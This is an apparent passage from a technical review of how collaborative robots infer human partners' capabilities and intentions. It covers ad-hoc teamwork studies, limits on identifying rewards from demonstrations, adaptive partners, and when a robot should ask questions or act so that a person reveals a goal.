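Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with programs that imitate people. For each kitchen, the program used in these tests learned from only three to five recorded games of about 1,200 steps each. Those games contain up to about 6,000 steps but come from at most five pairs of people, so a good score with these programs is weak evidence that an agent would work well with someone new.

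### Estimating what a partner can do

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) avoid training on a population. Their robot estimates what its partner can do, such as chop vegetables or handle plates, and keeps the estimate for later tasks. After each task, it samples 500 possible sets of capabilities, plans how a team with each set would have worked, and keeps the sets whose plans resemble what happened.

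With simulated partners in a household task, the robot identified nearly all of 20 capabilities within five tasks. The share of its actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with one type of partner and below 5% with another. In Overcooked, the robot identified 80% to 82% of ten capabilities correctly, but corrections hardly decreased with two of the three partner types. Many plans worked equally well there, so the robot could not tell from a partner's capabilities which plan they would follow.

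Tisnikar and colleagues then collected 225 runs from 15 people, each of whom played with certain actions forbidden. People rarely followed the single plan that the original method assumed, so it often rejected the correct set of capabilities. A second version, which considered up to 50 plans for each set, got 27% to 39% of the capabilities wrong, compared with 46% to 75% for the original.

This is a large improvement, but the earlier result was poor. In two of the three conditions, participants lacked three of the ten capabilities, so a robot that assumed they could do everything would have misjudged 30% of the capabilities. The better version misjudged 29% and 27% in those conditions.

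### Do these systems recover intent?

| Work | What the system infers | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | A cluster of similar ways of playing | The partner's next action |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Which of its own skills to use | The partner's path, for selected games |
| Zhang and colleagues | A list of numbers inside a network | How far the partner had been trained, or a person's reported experience |
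| Tisnikar and colleagues | A list of capabilities | The restrictions set by the researchers |

None of the four studies compared what the system inferred with what people said they wanted at the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their network represents a partner's general skill level but not specific intent. The skills in Ahmad and colleagues' agent are ways for the agent to act, and the reward that keeps these skills distinct doesn't refer to the partner. Their examples suggest that a skill may often go with a particular human path, but the reward does not require it.

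A summary of a partner's behaviour can be enough for choosing the next action, but it can also mislead the robot. Suppose that in training, slow partners usually want the nearest box. The robot could do well by going to the nearest box whenever its partner is slow, until it meets a slow partner who wants the far one. To test for this, researchers could collect intent labels for a few runs and check whether the system's internal summary predicts the reported target better than positions and recent steps alone.

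### When is an explicit model of a person worth it?

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared three ways for a robot to learn to work around a person. The first assumes that people act to maximise a reward and learns the weights of that reward's features. The second trains a neural network to predict the person's actions without that assumption. The third learns only what the robot should do, by trial and error. In their simulated driving task, trucks block two of three lanes, and the robot does best by merging in front of a human driver who will make room.

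The explicit model needed the least data. Although it was trained only on a person driving alone, the robot using it merged in front of the human driver from the start, because the model included the assumption that people avoid collisions. The prediction network was trained on recordings in which the robot drove steadily nearby, so its data contained few examples of people making room. Collecting new data while driving didn't help, because the network predicted no reaction to a merge, so the robot never tried one and the reaction never entered the data. The network matched the explicit model only when the researchers added examples of ideal robot driving, and it needed about ten times as much data. Trial and error needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed worse.

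Swamy and colleagues then deliberately made the explicit model wrong, for instance by simulating drivers who had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or refused to give way. It still did better when data were scarce, but some of that advantage was luck. The model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the robot merged, which helped it later in the run. With accurate predictions, the robot's planner would have missed that move because it did not look far enough ahead. All the drivers were simulated. Swamy and colleagues expect flexible networks to do better in general once they have enough of the right data.

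The 2026 studies still support different sides. Tisnikar and colleagues argue for an explicit model because a robot can reuse it in a different task, whereas a policy trained on a population usually works only in the task it was trained on. CECP weakens that objection because it worked in new kitchens, though always in the same game. It also needed 3 billion steps of practice, about a million times as many as BTIL's human training data contained. That much practice is easy to run in a video game, but for carrying a real box it would require a simulator of how people push and pull.

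None of these studies compares an explicit model of intent with an agent like CECP on the same task with the same amount of human data, so they don't show how much data it takes for one to start outperforming the other. Swamy and colleagues suggest combining the two, relying mostly on assumptions about people while data are scarce.

BTIL's prior offers a simple way to do this. A developer could give each row five imaginary observations, divided according to a noisily rational plan instead of equally among the actions. If the plan puts 88% on "right", the estimate for a row with no real observations starts at 88%. If Alice then goes right in only 10 of 20 real observations, the estimate falls to (4.4 + 10) / 25 ≈ 58%.

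## What would stay ambiguous with unlimited demonstrations?

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Alice's behavior in situations she keeps returning to is identifiable from demonstrations, because with enough observations a wrong prior stops mattering there. Other facts about her, often including the reasons for her behavior, would stay hidden however many runs Rob recorded, because several explanations predict exactly the same recordings.

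### Four reasons to go left

Suppose every recorded run starts the same way. A blue box is five steps to Alice's left and a red box is four steps to her right. Rob sets off to the left, and Alice goes to the left box first. She may prefer the blue box, have a habit of starting on the left, go wherever Rob goes, or want the nearer box and misjudge the distance. The table shows which way she would go first under each explanation if one thing changed.

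| Why she goes left | The boxes swap places | Rob heads right | Marks on the floor show the distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers the blue box | Right | Left | Left |
| She has a habit | Left | Left | Left |
| She defers to Rob | Left | Right | Left |
| She misjudges the distance | Left | Left | Right |

Alice's recorded choice has a probability of one under all four explanations, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each by the same number. If Rob starts out 40% confident that she prefers the blue box, he is still 40% confident after a million runs. Intent labels don't help either, because Alice would report "the left box" in all four cases.

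Recordings in which Rob sometimes headed right would test whether she defers to him, but those would be different data. Even if Rob saw all three changes, he would learn only what she does in each. If she went left every time, she might be acting from habit or because she likes that side of the room.

### Reward and decision procedure

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this last problem into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is a decision procedure that turns any reward into a policy π:

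p(R) = π

The planner p covers everything about how the person decides, including habits, mistakes and biases. The observer is assumed to know the policy π and the environment perfectly, so any remaining ambiguity can't come from a lack of data. The observer then has to infer both p and the reward function R from π.

They first show that every reward is compatible with every policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy π produces the same behaviour for any reward. The theorem covers a finite set of actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The proof is short because the theorem places no restriction on the planner.

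Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. If a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can rule out many wrong rewards. But if we don't know how rational the person is, more environments may not help, because a wrong reward can still be paired with a planner that reproduces whatever they do.

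The ambiguity matters if Rob acts on Alice's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy Rob follows, his loss under some possible reward is at least half the greatest possible loss.

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three unhelpful explanations of Alice's behaviour then do very well:

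- she wants nothing, and her planner always outputs what she in fact does;
- she earns a point for doing what she in fact does, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- she loses a point for doing what she in fact does, and takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any planner and reward that reproduce Alice's policy also describe it, because running the planner on the reward yields the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each of the three explanations above needs only that description and a few more lines of code, so each is among the shortest. This result requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and it would fail in some contrived languages.

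Favoring simple explanations also doesn't help distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which Alice wants the opposite and does whatever serves her worst. The noisily rational formula has the same symmetry. Suppose Alice makes a single choice where going left is worth 2 points, going right is worth nothing, and β = 1. She goes left 88% of the time. She would also go left 88% of the time if going left were worth −2 points and β were −1.

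Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, as a conjecture, that a sensible explanation takes a longer program than the three unhelpful ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a sensible explanation depends on more than the policy. The case against simplicity doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were among the shortest, its mirror image would be about as short.

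People nevertheless judge what others want every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption, that people tend to move towards what they want, makes β positive and removes the mirror image. Rob can therefore infer rewards if he makes assumptions about people, but his conclusions depend on how good those assumptions are.

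### When the assumptions are wrong

A wrong assumption can fit the recordings perfectly. Suppose Alice goes left in 88% of runs and loses 1 point for each extra step. Under the noisily rational policy, that percentage determines only that β times the difference in value between the two directions is 2. Going left is therefore worth 2 points more to her than going right if β is 1, but 20 points more if β is 0.1.

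If someone moves the left box ten steps further away, the difference falls to −8 in the first case, and Alice should go left in about 0.03% of runs. In the second case it falls to 10, and she should go left in 73%. We could therefore infer β from runs with the box at various distances, but not from more runs with the box in its original place.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model. They compared these parameters with those it would have picked under the true model.

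Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a discouraging result for tasks with continuous actions, such as the angle of a joystick. For any data set and any assumed model of a person's behaviour, the person's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters could still exceed half its largest possible value. The proof constructs such behaviour by changing the probability of exactly the actions in the data set. For instance, a person might be most likely to push the joystick at 31.4 degrees and very unlikely to push it at 31.5. Hong and colleagues consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

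The second theorem gives a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The model error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this error halves the bound. The guarantee requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, which included data from people, small model errors did not cause large errors in the inferred reward.

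Both theorems assume that the right model would lead to a unique reward, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The condition behind the guarantee is also hard to check, because it concerns how Alice's behaviour would change if her reward changed, and recordings of her pursuing one fixed reward cannot show that.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour, before inferences about reward become faulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, later concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which holds on average and only for log-concave policies, but it means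 that a model that predicts people's actions well may still be wrong about what they want.

### Rewards that depend on a partner

In a team, Alice's reward may depend on Rob's actions as well as her own, but recordings show only how she responded to the actions he took. Suppose both always go to the left box. The table gives two possible sets of rewards for Alice.

| | Rob goes left | Rob goes right |
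|---|---|---|
| She wants to be with Rob: reward for going left | 2 | 0 |
| She wants to be with Rob: reward for going right | 0 | 2 |
| She wants the left box: reward for going left | 2 | 1 |
| She wants the left box: reward for going right | 0 | 0 |

Both fit the recordings. If Rob went right, she would follow him in the first case and stay on the left in the second.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem for players in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare. An observer who sees both hunt the stag can conclude only that neither would gain by switching to the hare alone. The rewards for every other combination could be anything, including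 values that make the stag the best choice whatever the partner does or create equilibria that the original game lacks. The observer already knows everything about the game except the rewards, so more recordings of the same equilibrium would not help.

Players who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because they try every combination now and then. For a single decision by noisily rational players, Freihaut and Ramponi's result takes this form:

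Σ over Rob's actions of [P(Rob's action) × Alice's reward] = (1 / β) × log P(Alice's action) + constant

The constant is the same for all of Alice's actions, so even if Rob knows β, he can learn from her behaviour only her average reward for each action, weighted by how often he takes each of his own actions. Suppose Rob goes left 90% of the time, going right is worth nothing to Alice, and her choices show that going left is worth 1.8 to her on average. She may get 2 when he joins her and 0 when he doesn't, or 1.8 either way. If he starts going left only 10% of the time, going left is worth 0.2 to her on average in the first case and still 1.8 in the second. With β = 1, she would then go left 55% of the time in the first case and 86% in the second.

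Freihaut and Ramponi also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, but in a coordination game it is unique only if there is enough noise. For example, if Alice and Rob choose between two boxes and each earn 1 point if they choose the same box and nothing otherwise, there are three noisy equilibria whenever β is above 2.

They show that the rewards can be recovered up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's. Lifting heavy boxes meets neither condition, because Alice and Rob want the same outcome and lifting is worth something only if both do it.

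### Kindness or preference

Alice may also go left because Rob wants the left box and she cares about what he wants. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two motives with a simple model. For two people it is:

Alice's total reward = her own reward + λ × Rob's own reward

Alice's altruism level λ is the weight she gives Rob's reward relative to her own. It is zero if she is indifferent to his welfare and negative if she wants to harm him. Suppose her behaviour shows that she prefers going left to going right by 3 points, and Rob's own reward favours left by 2 points. Her own reward may favour left by 3 points while she is indifferent to his (λ = 0), or it may favour left by 1 point while she cares about his reward as much as her own (λ = 1). Observing her with a partner whose reward favours right by 2 points would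 separate these explanations, because she would still prefer left by 3 points if λ = 0 but would prefer right by 1 point if λ = 1.

The theorem makes this precise for games with n players and n + 1 people to choose them from. If the observer sees each person in two different groups, and the groups change the consequences of that person's actions in sufficiently different ways, the data determine everyone's altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. A rank condition on the transition probabilities defines "sufficiently different". The theorem also assumes that:

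- the players are in a noisy equilibrium, and the observer knows how noisy they are;
- they know each other's own rewards;
- each person's altruism is the same towards everyone;
- each person's own reward depends only on the situation and that person's action.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked two at a time. The learner received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in its estimates of the chefs' own rewards was 0.225 with one pair and 0.016 with three. The error in its estimates of their altruism fell from 0.076 to 0.008. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from seeing each chef with different partners. In randomly generated three-player games, however, another of their methods did nearly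 as well with one group as with several, so its prior assumptions may sometimes make up for seeing only one group.

The second assumption is strong for Alice and Rob. If Alice doesn't know which box Rob wants, she has to infer it from his actions, and her behaviour will change as she learns.

### Ambiguity that costs something

Rob might not care which reward is right if all the candidates led him to the same decision. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) ask whether a learner can choose well even if it can't identify the right reward. In their setting, a leader commits to a policy, a follower responds, and the learner has to use the follower's past responses to find a good policy for the leader.

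They prove that this is impossible in some games if the leader has always used the same policy. No algorithm can then guarantee, with probability above one half, that the leader's loss will be below a certain positive amount, whichever policy the leader used and however many responses the learner has seen. The follower is noisily rational, its reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each round consists of one decision. In other games, a fixed policy may reveal enough.

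In the 90% example, as long as Rob keeps to the same mixture of left and right, Alice's choices determine only the difference between her average rewards for the two directions. Whether she would follow him if he always went right depends on the separate rewards that those averages combine. Bergerault and colleagues avoid this problem by having the leader deliberately vary its policy.

### Predictions outside the recorded setting

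Knowing Alice's reward would still not be enough to predict her choice in a new setting, because that choice also depends on what she believes will happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They write about AI systems, but their assumptions could also describe a person. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the recorded setting. They also assume that the observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has data on every available decision.

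Suppose a side door is open in some runs and shut in others, and someone now props it open for good. Runs with an open door are only a partial guide to what Alice expects. The door may have been open on quiet days, when everything went better. For the runs in which it was shut, the data don't show what she thinks would have happened if someone had opened it, so the expected utility could be anything from 0 to 1. If p is the share of runs with an open door, whichever box she chose, Rob can be sure that she won't go right only if:

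p × average utility of going left − [p × average utility of going right + (1 − p)] > 0

Both averages come from the runs with an open door. For the other runs, the first term uses the worst possible value for going left, 0, and the bracket uses the best possible value for going right, 1. If the averages are 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right, and the door was open in 90% of runs, the result is 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53, which rules out going right. If the door was open in 30% of runs, the result is 0.27 − 0.76 = −0.49, and Rob can't rule out anything. More runs would make the averages more precise without changing the answer.

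This is a simple case of Bellot and colleagues' first theorem, which covers changes that fix some variables at known values. The condition is exact, so if it fails for every pair of decisions, each decision is the best one under some model of the world that fits all the data. In their example, an AI system chooses medical treatments. When a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed value, two models that fit all the earlier data imply opposite treatments.

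If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. Data from several settings narrow the possibilities. Weaker assumptions widen them, such as assuming only that the agent's beliefs about the recorded setting are approximately right. When Alice misjudges the distance to the left box, her beliefs are only approximately right, so the exact version of the theorem does not cover her.

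### Partners who keep adapting

Alice may also change how she behaves as she gets used to Rob. Recordings of her with an earlier partner then show habits she may not keep, and Rob has to learn about her while she is still learning about him.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible partner. Their proof uses a game that never ends. In each round, Alice and Rob each choose one of N boxes, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one.

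A partner who never forgave a first mistake would make the result trivial, so the theorem considers only partners who always give Rob another chance. Whatever has happened before, if he commits to one box for good, his long-run average score with that box is always the same. Even so, for three or more boxes and any learning algorithm, there is a forgiving partner with whom Rob's expected average falls short of the best fixed choice by at least:

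½ × [(N − 2) / N − δ]²

Here δ can be as small as one likes. The shortfall is about 0.06 points per round with three boxes and 0.32 with ten.

The proof works because Alice can exploit any way that Rob explores. If Rob eventually settles on one box, Alice chooses at random until he has probably settled, and she would reliably have joined him only at a box he was unlikely to settle on. If he never stops trying different boxes, she predicts how long he will stay with each and waits a little longer than that before joining him. In both cases he mostly sees random choices and never learns what he would have gained by being patient.

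Such a partner has to know Rob's algorithm and needs no goal of her own. If chance determines whether the algorithm ever settles, she might need a strategy that no computer could carry out. It is still an open question whether some algorithm can succeed with every forgiving partner whose strategy a computer could carry out.

A milder version of the problem arises when a teammate learns in an ordinary way. Suppose Alice goes to whichever of two boxes Rob has chosen most often so far. After he has gone left 100 times, he has to go right more than 100 times before she follows. If he stopped after 50, he might wrongly conclude that she never would. Earlier algorithms could guarantee success only by assuming that some fixed length of trial is enough, which isn't true with a partner like Alice.

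Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt for a reason. One version is a hierarchy of reasoning in which level-0 players follow fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to level-0 players, and level-2 players take into account that their partner is adapting.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built a training method on this hierarchy. Two cooks in a version of Overcooked must settle on one of three recipes without talking, and each must contribute an ingredient. The researchers wrote the level-0 cooks by hand and trained level-1 cooks to adapt to them. They then froze the level-1 cooks and trained the robot with them.

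With new level-1 partners, the robot succeeded in 82% of episodes, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with fixed partners. Five other network designs also improved, from 35–56% to 68–92%. In a study with 25 people, teams with the NestRL robot delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with an earlier method, PACE. Only the NestRL teams improved over the five episodes of a round.

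These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the new level-1 partners came from the same training procedure as the old ones and adapted as the robot expected. The study with people is a stronger test, but it covers only one short game. NestRL's advantage over PACE probably comes from practising with adaptive partners, not from its network design, since PACE did as well as NestRL in simulation (83%) once Biswas and colleagues trained it the same way.

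In the simulations, the robot often succeeded by leading. It committed to a recipe before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and the partner adopted its choice in 84% of those episodes. A robot can therefore cooperate well without learning what its partner would have preferred. If Rob heads right and Alice follows, they move the box, but Rob still doesn't know whether Alice wanted to move the other box first.

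### Methods that learn a policy for each intent

Most of these theorems concern rewards, which BTIL does not infer. It learns only Alice's policy and intent dynamics, under an objective that its designer supplies. The table shows which results still matter when BTIL has unlimited, correctly labelled demonstrations.

| Result | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann: reward and planner | No | BTIL does not divide Alice's policy into a reward and a planner. |
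| Hong and colleagues, Skalse and Abate: wrong models of people | Only if the designer adds such a model | A noisily rational prior, for instance, determines the policy wherever there are no data. |
| Freihaut and Ramponi, Villin and Dimitrakakis: rewards in teams | Not if the teammates really share the objective | BTIL does not have to infer what either teammate values. |
| Bergerault and colleagues: a fixed leader | In part | There is no reward to infer, but Alice's response to anything Rob never did is still missing. |
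| Bellot and colleagues: new settings | Yes | BTIL assumes less about Alice than the theorem does, so it has even less to predict from. |
| Loftin and Oliehoek: adaptive partners | Yes, if Alice changes her ways as she gets to know Rob | BTIL can represent her reacting to Rob during a run, but it assumes that she always reacts in the same way. |

With such data, we could determine Alice's policy and intent dynamics by counting, in every situation that keeps recurring, provided her intent is the only thing she carries over from one step to the next. Without labels, the names of the intents would remain arbitrary.

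BTIL does not infer a reward, which avoids the problems of doing so but limits what it can predict. If Rob heads right for the first time, BTIL's tables have no data on what Alice does next, so it falls back on its uniform prior. DTIL's neural networks would extrapolate from similar situations, but the recordings could not show whether they were right. A method that had inferred a reward could make a definite prediction, but the prediction would be correct only if the method had assumed the right one of the four reasons for going left.

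## Can the robot find out by acting or asking?

A recording contains only the situations that happened to arise, but Rob can create new ones. In the example with four possible reasons for Alice going left, Rob had always gone left too. He can head right and see what she does. Suppose he assigns a 40% probability to a preference for the blue box and 20% each to habit, deference and a misjudged distance. If she follows him, deference is the only explanation left. If she goes left anyway, he can rule out deference, and the probability that she prefers the blue box rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 50%.

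He could also ask her questions, even about situations that have never arisen, such as what she would do if the boxes swapped places. But she may not know the answer. If she misjudges the distance, she will sincerely tell him that the left box is nearer.

### When is a question worth the time?

Suppose Alice wants box A or box B, and Rob is 70% sure that she wants A. If he goes to the wrong box, the team loses eight steps. He has four options:

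- He can commit to A, which loses 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 steps on average.
- He can ask, which takes two steps and tells him the right box.
- He can wait for one step and watch. The routes to the two boxes are similar from where Alice is, so she steps left with a probability of 60% if she wants A and 40% if she wants B.
- He can step onto the part of the route that both boxes share, so that Alice has to go round him. This costs the team one step. She passes him on the left with a probability of 90% if she wants A and 10% if she wants B.

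Waiting is the worst choice here, because nothing Alice is likely to do would change where Rob goes. Even if she steps right, the probability of A falls to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18) = 61%, so he still goes to A. Waiting uses a step and leaves him as likely to be wrong as before, for a total of 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 steps. Standing on the shared route leaves a 10% chance of a mistake, for a total of 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8 steps.

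| Average steps lost | 50% sure of A | 70% sure of A | 90% sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Wait one step | 4.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Ask | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Step onto the shared route | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Asking beats committing when:

probability of being wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of the question

With these numbers, Rob should ask rather than commit if he is less than 75% sure. If the boxes were so close together that a mistake wasted only three steps, committing would waste at most 1.5 steps on average, and asking would never be worthwhile.

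Whether the robot should ask or step onto the route depends on how reliable the evidence is. If Alice passed on the expected side only 80% of the time, the manoeuvre would take 2.6 steps on average, and asking would be better. If she misunderstood one question in twenty, asking would take 2.4 steps on average, the same as committing.

Some researchers set the price of a question by convention instead of measuring the time it takes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a household robot that helps someone over several days and can ask about their intent or the specific help they need. They score the robot by its clarification utility:

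utility = share of steps with correct help / (1 + questions per step)

On this measure, a robot that never asks and helps correctly 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that asks at every step and is always right scores only 0.5. The measure therefore penalizes questions heavily, and every question carries the same penalty. In the experiments, robots that could ask generally inferred people's needs better than robots that could not. A language model prompted with a few examples of when to ask was highly accurate but asked the most questions. Policies trained to decide when to ask were about as accurate and asked fewer questions.

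People's patience may matter more than the time questions take. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) cites findings that people see robots as more intelligent and collaborative when communication goes both ways, but notes that nobody had explored how often robots should communicate. He et al. count questions, but simulated people answered them, so the results don't show when a real person would get annoyed.

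### Steering people to reveal their goals

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that deliberately create informative situations. They call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would act differently in it. Their general measure adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

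M(state, history) = Σ over pairs of goals of D(action probabilities under one goal, action probabilities under the other)

D is a distance between two sets of probabilities, such as half the sum of their absolute differences. With that distance, D for Alice's next move is 0.8 if Rob stands on the shared route and 0.2 if he only waits.

In one cooking task, a robot and a person take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot looks four actions ahead, weighing how many dishes an action would suit against how much it expects to learn about the person's goal. If the most likely dishes are a parfait and oatmeal, the robot fetches a spoon, which both require. As the robot completes the shared steps, the person has to do something more specific, such as fetching sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal.

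The recipes took 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible needed 7.0 extra steps, because it often took actions that suited only the wrong dish. A version that ignored earlier actions needed 9.5 extra steps, and Bayesian Delegation, the method from *Too many cooks*, needed 11.0. The comparison with Bayesian Delegation is somewhat unfair, since it was designed for cooks who work at the same time, and Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to turn-taking.

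The other task was hide-and-seek, with a robot as the seeker. The robot briefly let the hider see it, which made the hider try to evade it. Then the robot moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. This strategy caught simulated hiders faster than two simpler strategies in all four environments. With physical robots, it took 27 time steps on average, and the other strategies took 39 and 24 steps longer.

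These results are weak evidence of how people would react, because programs played the human part in the simulations and one of the researchers played it with the physical robots. Ghose and colleagues did not survey anyone about whether they noticed or minded the influence. The simulated people also made no mistakes and could not pause, so they had to reveal something at every turn.

### Does the robot reveal the goal or change it?

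The method assumes that a person keeps the same goal throughout the task, so the robot's actions can reveal that goal but not change it. A real cook who had planned to make oatmeal, however, might see the robot fetch yogurt and decide to make a parfait instead. In the NestRL simulations, partners did usually adopt the robot's recipe when the robot committed to one first.

Suppose half of people want the left box and half want the right. Rob steps left to see what his partner does, and 30% of people who wanted the right box go left with him. Then 65% of people go left, and 15 / 65 = 23% of them originally wanted the right box. This hardly matters for the current task, because Rob needs to know where his partner is going now, but it does matter if he uses the observation to predict what she would choose without him or to judge which box she would rather move first.

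A developer could test for this effect by having Rob only watch in some runs, chosen at random. If 50% of people go left when he watches and 65% when he steps left, his step is changing their choices. Rob can also use actions that favour neither goal. He can fetch a spoon, which suits both a parfait and oatmeal, or stand in the middle of the shared route, which need not favour either box. His questions should also favour neither goal, since "Shall we take the left box?" may prompt Alice to agree to a plan she didn't have.

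### Goals that are not on a list

So far, Rob has always had a list of possible goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) removed the list in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their system, BALI, starts from a loose request, such as one for something sweet and healthy. A language model proposes and scores dishes that fit the request, the actions so far and a one-sentence summary of the interaction. As the person continues, BALI drops dishes that no longer fit and adds new ones. A language model also scores how relevant each available action is to each dish and each stated preference. BALI adds up these scores over possible sequences of actions and takes the first action of the best sequence.

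It asks a question when its uncertainty is high enough:

−Σ over goals of [p(goal) × log p(goal)] > C × log(number of goals)

The left side is the entropy, which is zero if one goal is certain and highest if all goals are equally likely. C is the penalty for interrupting. It jumps after each question, so that the robot does not ask several in a row, and then falls steadily to a minimum. With two boxes, the entropy is 88% of its maximum when Rob is 70% sure and 47% when he is 90% sure, so he would ask if C were below 0.88 in the first case and below 0.47 in the second.

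This rule ignores how serious a mistake would be. It gives the same result whether choosing the wrong box would waste eight steps or one. It also uses only the current uncertainty, so it can trigger a question even if no available question would help. BALI estimates how useful an answer would be only when choosing what to ask, and it picks the question with the largest expected reduction in entropy. If the possible dishes are oatmeal and a parfait, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled identifies the dish, while asking about fruit may not.

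The researchers tested BALI in 967 simulated runs, which averaged 22.7 steps. Each simulated cook made one of 30 dishes, but the robot did not have the list of dishes. A mistake is an extra step by the robot.

| Method | Mistakes per run | Top guess correct | Goal among top three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
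| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD, which infers goals from dialogue | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Even without questions, BALI made less than half as many mistakes as the other methods, although its top guess was hardly better than GOOD's. Much of its advantage must therefore come from choosing actions that suit several likely dishes. BALI asked 1.9 questions on average, which improved its top guess considerably but prevented only 0.8 to 1.8 mistakes per run. Questions save time only if answering one takes less time than a mistaken step.

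A known list still helps. When BALI had the list of 30 dishes and could ask questions, it made 1.6 mistakes per run. When it also had many recorded ways of making each dish, it made none and asked only 1.2 questions. The evidence from people is limited, because only three members of the research group tried the system on a physical robot. The system took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each action. Like the 2026 study, this one assumed that people never change their goal.

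In the box task, an open list could include intents that a designer forgot, such as checking whether the path is clear. But naming an intent does not show how Alice behaves when she has it. BALI uses a language model to judge which actions are relevant, and the model's judgements may not match her habits.

### Reading intent from images

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can also propose a person's goal without training on that person. *HINT-Plan* (Liu, Palmieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes. The model received a series of images from a fixed camera, a map of the rooms and objects, and the robot's task. It had to describe the person's goal as a set of facts, such as a particular mug being in the sink. A planner then worked out compatible actions for the robot and the person.

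GPT-5.6 Sol inferred the person's full goal correctly in 63.5% of 2,400 trials. A planner using the inferred goal achieved both goals without a conflict in 69.7% of trials, compared with 35.5% when the same model wrote the plan directly. When Liu and colleagues gave the planner the person's true goal, it succeeded in 96.4% of trials, so most of the failures came from errors in inferring the goal.

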